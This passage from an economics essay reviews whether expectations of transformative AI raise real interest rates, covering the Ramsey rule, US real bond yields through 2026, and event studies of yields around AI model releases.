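Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had conceded part of this in their 2023 paper. Besides their exceptions for new goods, for people who care only about relative spending and for a boom that nobody foresees, they accept that uncertainty lowers rates. If growth varies around its average in a particular way (a lognormal distribution), the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

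where V is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. With σ at 1, growth of 30% instead of 2% adds 28 points to the rate, and V would have to be 0.56 to cancel this. That is a standard deviation of about 75 percentage points a year, so this kind of uncertainty is unlikely to wipe out the effect of an explosive boom. It can more easily hide the effect of a modest one.

Chow and colleagues concede less about inequality in their 2023 paper. They consider economies in which the interest rate depends on a "marginal saver", the person who most wants to save, and conclude that growth still raises rates. In the simplest of these economies, the risks to that person's income don't depend on how fast the economy grows, whereas Maresca's workers are marginal savers whose income falls because of the growth.

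The authors say the prospect of extinction raises interest rates in every model they considered. A LessWrong reader disagreed, citing a rule from card games that a player who can win only by drawing one particular card should play as if that card is coming, since otherwise nothing they do matters. The reader argued that people who fear extinction should likewise plan for surviving it. The weakness of this advice is that people still benefit from money they spend before extinction.

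However, people who expect the world to end soon may gain little by spending more now. Another reader imagined a woman with $5 million to spend over 50 years, who learns that there is a 50% chance of the world ending in five. If she can move money between years at zero interest, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for the first five years and $91,000 a year after that, instead of $100,000 every year. This benefits her only as much as a 3% rise in spending would. In the essay's model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years adds 13 percentage points to the 30-year interest rate, but only if people bother to act on gains of this size.

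## What bond markets have shown since the essay

Real interest rates have risen since Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay, but by much less than their model implies for short timelines. The 30-year real rate on US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022. It was 2.75% on 31 March 2026, when Halperin recorded the Mercatus Center podcast episode *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). It reached 3.05% in mid-July, the highest since the government began selling 30-year inflation-linked bonds again in 2010, according to Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026). *The Scott Bessent Trade* (Kotok, 2026) gives about 2.95% for 24 September.

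The 10-year real rate kept rising in the autumn. It climbed from 2.63% to 2.92% between 6 and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026), and *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reports a slightly higher rate in early December. Lenders usually want a higher rate for 30 years than for 10, so the 30-year real rate was probably above 3% by then.

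Much of the rise in the 30-year real rate came early. Its monthly average rose from 1.42% in January 2023 to 2.48% that October, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*. It then fell below 2% before recovering, and averaged 2.73% in May 2026. That was only a quarter of a point higher than in October 2023, after more than two and a half years of rapid progress in AI.

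Halperin called the March figure the highest in 20 or 25 years, but within historical norms. The record is 4.40%, from the first sales of these bonds between 1998 and 2001. He thought the March figure was far below what rates would be if investors shared San Francisco's beliefs about AI. He thinks growth of 10% a year or more would push rates up a lot, while growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them. He therefore uses interest rates only to rule out the most extreme scenario on a short horizon.

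The essay's model added 13.0 percentage points to the 30-year rate for a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027. At the end of 2026, it would add the same amount for a 50% chance by the end of 2031, again five years away. The rate actually rose 1.15 points by March 2026 and about 1.45 by July. Even if AI had caused all of it, that rise would correspond in the essay's table to only a 20% to 25% chance of transformative AI by 2043.

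### Other reasons for the rise

AI probably did not cause all of the rise. Halperin attributes the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy, and thinks borrowing by AI companies is probably adding to it. He mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest ever issued by a financially sound company. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the 2026 increase mostly to inflation from the war in Iran, along with heavier government and corporate borrowing.

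Inflation on its own should raise ordinary bond yields more than real ones. But Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields between late February and late September 2026 came from real yields. One explanation is that investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its own rate in response to inflation, a worry CBS News describes in *Why the bond market is freaking out*. Monetary policy doesn't explain every movement, though. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower* that the 10-year yield was falling at the end of November even as the Federal Reserve prepared to raise rates.

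Data-centre borrowing complicates the evidence because it raises interest rates through a different mechanism from the one in the essay. A company that borrows billions to build data centres competes with other borrowers for savings, which pushes rates up even if lenders think the AI boom is a bubble. Some of the rise may therefore be due to AI even if nobody expects AI to make them very rich or kill them.

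### How the bet turned out

The essay recommended betting on higher real rates, and they rose. An increase of 1.15 points lowers the price of a fund with a duration of 20 by about 23%, or about 20% after correcting for duration's tendency to overstate large losses.

A short seller, who borrows the fund's shares and sells them, keeps much less than that, because they must pay the lender the interest and inflation compensation on the shares. Over the 39 months to March 2026, those payments, about 2% and 3% a year respectively, would have cut the gain to roughly 5%. The borrowing fees that a LessWrong reader had found, 4% to 6.4% a year, would have turned that into a loss. A professional who paid lower fees and earned interest on the cash from the sale could still have made a profit.

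A 30-year inflation-linked bond that the US government sold in 2026 provides a check on this arithmetic. Tipswatch reports that its yield was 2.473% at its first auction in February and 2.973% in August. Before inflation compensation, its price fell about 10%, from about $98 to $88.32, as expected with a duration of 20 when the yield rises half a point. But a short seller would have owed about 3% for the inflation adjustment over those six months and more than 1% in interest, leaving a profit of about 6% before fees, even with perfect timing.

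The essay's other suggestion, borrowing at a fixed rate and spending the money, worked out better. Someone who borrowed for 30 years at the end of 2022 locked in a real rate more than one percentage point lower than a similar borrower would have paid in 2026.

Neither result is evidence that AI raised rates. The bet pays the same amount whether yields rise because of AI, a war or a government deficit, so a trader who made money on it may have been wrong about the reason. To find out whether investors respond to AI, researchers need to separate news about AI from everything else that moves bonds.

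### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tried to do this by measuring changes in bond yields around the release of new AI models. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to December 2025.

Yields fell on both ordinary and inflation-linked bonds. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points for some lengths of bond, and it lasted for about six weeks after the release. The declines tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders already had access. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

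Andrews and Farboodi then divided the releases using forecasts from Metaculus. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where the forecast moved earlier.

With so few releases, a pattern like this could be luck, so they ran two main tests. The first replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced a change as large. The second kept the release dates but shifted the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The results are p-values, which give the probability of a change at least this large if releases had no effect on yields and the test's other assumptions held. These are corrected for the number of different bonds tested:

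| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with AI expected sooner | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with AI expected later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, the evidence for the 17 releases is good in the shorter window and weaker in the longer one, which includes more unrelated news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller p-value to account for testing two windows. Doing so gives 0.014 with random dates and 0.06 with shifted yields. They also checked whether yields fell more when the forecast moved more, and the p-value was 0.003 in the shorter window and 0.441 in the longer one.

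The result doesn't depend on any single release. That it might was a reasonable worry, since GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Removing certain pairs or trios of dates makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. For longer bonds, the decline also remains when Andrews and Farboodi control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

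This result is mixed evidence for the essay. If yields move when AI progress is faster than expected, at least some bond investors are paying attention, contrary to what the leading critic on the forums believed. They might be thinking about ordinary productivity or jobs, though, rather than 30% growth. But yields fell, and under the essay's mechanism faster progress should raise them.

### Why yields might fall

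Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the fall with a simple model, similar to the essay's, in which everyone shares in the economy's growth. In this model, lower yields mean investors expect slower growth in consumption, or think an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) is less likely. To explain the fall, the average release would have to reduce expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points.

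Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of yearly risk. Both totals are hard to believe. For investors to lower the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 2.93 points, they must have started with a chance at least that high. The essay's baseline, which it argued market prices did not reflect, began at 2%. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the numbers surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible.

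They could also partly test the idea that investors had come to see extreme outcomes as less likely. Extinction or unlimited abundance would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in the chance of either should move both prices in the same proportion. Instead, longer ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones, so a lower chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Investors may also have come to expect less inflation in the long run.

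In other explanations, yields fall even though expected growth rises. In Maresca's 2026 model, workers who fear for their wages buy safe bonds. In Caballero's savings-glut model, the extra savings of the wealthy lower rates, and low rates then help sustain high share prices and more investment in AI. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot settle which of these explanations is right. Neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia rose unusually around the releases, which is a difficulty for the savings-glut explanation. If AI news made shareholders richer, some of the gains should have shown up in these prices, though gains at companies not yet on the stock market would not have.

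The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron suggest that AI makes US government debt safer. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower yield on its debt. Most of the evidence is against this explanation. The cost of insuring US government debt against default for five years barely changed around the releases, even though five-year yields fell. If the government alone had become a safer borrower, the gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened after good news about AI, but it did not. This second test is less conclusive because the same news could have made companies safer too.

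The data-centre explanation for rising rates also fits these results poorly. If good news about AI makes companies want to borrow and invest more, yields should rise around releases. The study measures only the weeks around particular dates, however, so borrowing may still have helped push rates up over several years.

None of these theories explains why yields didn't rise around the 13 releases when forecasters came to expect AI later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around these releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. However, almost all of that difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise.

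### Open and closed models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) shows how much the result depends on which releases are counted. An earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covered mostly closed models, which their makers keep on their own computers. Björkegren added many more open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases.

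Yields again fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases, but they rose by about 0.1 points around the open ones. Across all the releases, the effect was hard to distinguish from zero. That removes the puzzle of the implausibly large totals, but it doesn't explain why yields moved in opposite directions when the technology is similar and forecasts of AGI moved in much the same way around both kinds of release.

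Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will receive the gains from AI, or that open models encourage more companies to borrow and build their own systems. Open-weight models are often Chinese and usually less capable, but neither difference explained the pattern. The two kinds of release may also have coincided by chance with different economic news.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts closer and those that pushed them back, although that division produced Andrews and Farboodi's strongest results. Andrews and Farboodi, however, got results similar to their main ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for open-weight models. The rise in yields that Björkegren found around open releases is also less certain than the fall around closed ones, and in some tests it is hard to distinguish from the general upward trend.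 With about 20 releases in each group, both ways of dividing them need testing on the models released since.

### Forecasts of AGI and forecasts of growth

By autumn 2026, leaders of AI companies were predicting AGI within a few years, while the 30-year real rate was about 3%. These are easier to reconcile because AGI is usually defined by what an AI system can do, while the essay's benchmark is 30% growth or extinction. The Metaculus question that Andrews and Farboodi used to divide the releases requires a single system to pass a demanding conversation test, handle general robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge, but it doesn't require any change in the economy. Metaculus has a separate question on when world output will grow by more than 30% in a year. By June 2026 it had 144 forecasters, compared with more than 1,900 for the question about general AI.

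If human-level AI meant immediate 30% annual growth or extinction, a 95% chance of it arriving between late 2023 and 2040 would be about 17% a year, and the essay's model would add roughly 17 percentage points to the 30-year rate. Investors might disagree with the forecasters, or the essay might be wrong about how rates respond. A system could also meet the Metaculus criteria years before the economy had built enough robots, factories and power stations to grow at anything like 30%.

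Halperin's expectations allow for such a delay. He thinks AI could plausibly bring something like the boom of the late 1990s, with AI companies' revenues growing very fast but the economy nowhere near 30% growth in the next five years. He still thinks a dramatic acceleration is possible later, perhaps 20 years on, if AI comes close to automating all human work.
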